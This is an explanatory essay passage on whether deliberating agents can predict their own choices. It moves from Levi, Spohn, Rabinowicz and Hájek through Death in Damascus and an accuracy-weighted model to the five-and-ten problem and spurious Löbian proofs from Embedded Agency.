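An agent can become attached to a forecast of its own choice only if it can make one. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent cannot forecast its choice while it is still deciding. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing cannot be certain which option they will take, and the strong thesis is that they cannot assign any probabilities to their options.

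The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis by linking probabilities to bets. Suppose a woman slightly prefers option B to option A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. She would accept a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because she could choose A and gain 5. She would refuse one that costs 4 and pays 6, because she would gain only 2. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if her bets revealed a probability for A, she should accept both or refuse both. Spohn concluded that she has no such probability.

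Rabinowicz replies that this argument assumes she is certain to choose A once she has taken the bet, which even the weak thesis rules out. The argument could instead assume that she thinks she would probably choose A, but then it shows only that offering her the bet changes the probability. The bet would be a poor way to measure her probability, but she could still have one. This weaker version would also rule out probabilities for a person's future choices, which Levi allowed.

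Levi argued that an agent with probabilities for its options would have to give every inferior option a probability of zero to keep its bets coherent. He also held that an option is not available to someone who is certain they won't take it. Only the best options would then be available, so rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to choose an option and bet on it without being willing to make the bet by itself. A driver behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi maintains his thesis in a reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

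Spohn also argued more simply that the probability of an act is useless to the person choosing it. Stephen White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees about the present choice. Thinking you will probably stay in bed gives you no reason to stay there. It also gives you no reason to get up, because deciding to get up would make the prediction false and so remove the reason. Rabinowicz answers that a probability may exist even if it is useless. He adds that it may in fact be useful, since people can save time by not thinking hard about unattractive options they are unlikely to choose.

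Spohn's simpler argument works only if the agent gives no weight to accuracy (w = 0). If an agent values accuracy and has forecast that it will stay in bed, it has a reason to stay there. This supports keeping accuracy out of the agent's reasons for acting, but it does not show that the agent has no forecast.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the strong thesis has implausible consequences. A diner choosing a drink can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. The thesis would also rule out probabilities for other events that the person deliberating thinks depend on the choice. Suppose a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He couldn't give any probability to her worrying until he had decided. Hájek also finds it odd that a person's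 probabilities should vanish when deliberation starts, without any new evidence, and come back when it ends.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are common. An old airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are spinning. Similarly, suppose Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it, then finds new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over, it would be misleading to report that she is still 75 per cent sure, but she has not yet reached a new figure.

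We could also say that she keeps the old figure and marks it as out of date. Liu and Price therefore think that part of the dispute is about what to call a credence. They think the thesis has a sound core, and they connect that core with the special way people know their own present states of mind. For the weighted model, what we call the old figure matters less than whether anyone will score it. An agent that will be scored on yesterday's forecast has a reason to fulfil it, even if it has no current credence about what it will do.

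Hieronymi rejects even the weak thesis. Suppose a close friend tells you that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust her judgement enough to be sure she is right. You may still have to make the decision, and as the reasons for adopting become clearer, your confidence in her prediction can only grow. According to Hieronymi, a decision is pointless when it would have no effect. It makes no sense to decide whether to develop a genetic disease, even if the chance is only 30 per cent. Whether you adopt the child still depends on your decision, even if the outcome is certain.

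### Planning around one's own faults

In the adoption case, the predicted choice is also the one you think best. But White focuses on people who expect to choose badly. In one of his examples, you want to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. He argues that you should consider sending an email instead.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects to this kind of reasoning. He argues that whether you are cruel is up to you, so you evade responsibility if you predict it when you should be deciding it. White replies that you can predict your cruelty and still accept that it would be your own choice, because you are admitting only that a resolution made now may not last through the phone call.

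A simple way to decide is to compare expected values. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −20 and an email 3. Calling then has the higher expected value only if the chance that you will stay kind is above 23/30, or about 0.77.

White thinks this method lets people excuse too much. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually. He decides to tell it now to impress a popular crowd. If he is right about himself, he loses nothing by telling it early and gains some popularity. But he is using his prediction as an excuse to do what he already wanted to do.

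White therefore proposes that a predicted failure can justify a second-best plan only through reasons that do not conflict with the best plan. Concern for your mother's feelings qualifies, because it is a reason to send the email and would also be a reason to be kind on the phone. Pierre's wish to be popular conflicts with keeping the secret, so he may not count it. He could, however, reveal the secret now if he expected to reveal it later in a way that would harm his friend more. By the same test, wanting his prediction about himself to be correct would not justify the betrayal.

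Preparing for a failure can also help cause it. Patty is trying to quit smoking but expects to relapse, so she keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes to save $10 later. Saving the money does not conflict with quitting for good, so White's limit allows it. But having cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely. White suggests that people should perhaps give less weight to the cost of failure when an action, such as throwing the packet away, would help them succeed. He is unsure whether this needs a separate rule, because the benefits of quitting may already outweigh the $10.

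### When every prediction counts against itself

Expecting to make a choice can also be a reason not to make it. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a well-known case called *Death in Damascus*, in which you must travel to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will choose and is waiting there. His predictions are almost always right, but he doesn't watch you, so he won't move if you change your mind now.

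Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and treat Death's predictions as perfect. If you think you will probably go to Aleppo, you should think that Death is probably in Aleppo. Causal decision theory, which evaluates each act by what it would bring about, then gives these values:

| Credence that you will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Damascus |
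| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Aleppo |

As soon as you lean towards one city, the other looks better. Rabinowicz describes this as feedback within deliberation and counts it as evidence that people do have probabilities for their own options, since those probabilities explain why they waver. Only a credence of 1/2 is stable, because neither city looks better at that point. If Aleppo were more pleasant, by an amount worth 0.2 whether or not you survived, the stable credence in going there would be 0.6.

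Gallow faults causal decision theory for giving advice that changes with your prediction, since a choice shouldn't stop being permissible just because you are about to make it. But he thinks the theory is right that, whichever city you travel to, you should believe the other one would have saved your life.

His companion case, *Cake in Damascus*, reverses the effect. A fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted you would go to. The more strongly you expect to go to Aleppo, the better Aleppo looks, so certainty that you will go to either city is self-fulfilling, and a credence of 1/2 is unstable.

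A strong enough concern for accuracy turns the first case into something like the second. Let a be your credence that you will go to Aleppo, and subtract w times the Brier loss of that forecast from the value of each option. Aleppo's advantage over Damascus is then

(1 − 2a)(1 − w).

If w is below 1, the agent still wants to avoid the city it expects to visit. If w is above 1, it wants to go there, so an agent that was certain it would go to Aleppo would go, even though it believed that Death was waiting there and that Damascus was safe.

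### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that gives no weight to accuracy can also take the £5 because of what it believes about itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with a program whose only goal is money.

The program is given its own source code and the rule that it receives whichever note it takes. Before choosing, it searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. It takes the £5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the £10. Surprisingly, it does find such a proof if it searches for long enough.

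Let S be the statement "If the program takes the £5, it gets £5, and if it takes the £10, it gets nothing." The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program finds it and takes the £5.
2. S is then true. The program gets £5, and it does not take the £10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
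3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the program can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S. The program therefore proves S and takes the £5.

The proof is valid, but it gives no good reason to refuse the £10. *Embedded Agency* calls it a "spurious proof". Like a self-fulfilling prediction, it makes its own conclusion true. More thinking doesn't help, because the program has made no logical mistake to discover. If the program searches for short proofs first, it will find the correct comparison in this simple case. But when the payoffs are harder to work out, a spurious proof may be shorter.

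Replacing proofs with probabilities does not solve the problem. A program that is certain it will take the £5 cannot calculate what to expect given that it takes the £10, because the calculation would divide by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then associate turning right with being damaged, and turn left to avoid the damage.

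People can usually see what is wrong with this reasoning. Gallow gives an example in which you can take either $1 or $100, and a reliable oracle announces that you will take the $1. He says you should take the $100. Even if you know that you will take the $1, that doesn't make it inevitable. If you took the $100, the oracle would have been wrong or would have said something else. Similarly, knowing that you will sleep through a meeting doesn't excuse staying in bed.

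Gallow's advice covers which note the program should take, but not how it should work out the consequences of a choice it can prove it will not make. *Embedded Agency* points out that most theories of "what would happen if" do not cover logically impossible conditions.

A practical alternative is to make the program occasionally choose at random. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn from experience that taking the £10 pays £10. If it then took the £5 once in every hundred choices, the experiments would cost it an average of 5p a choice.
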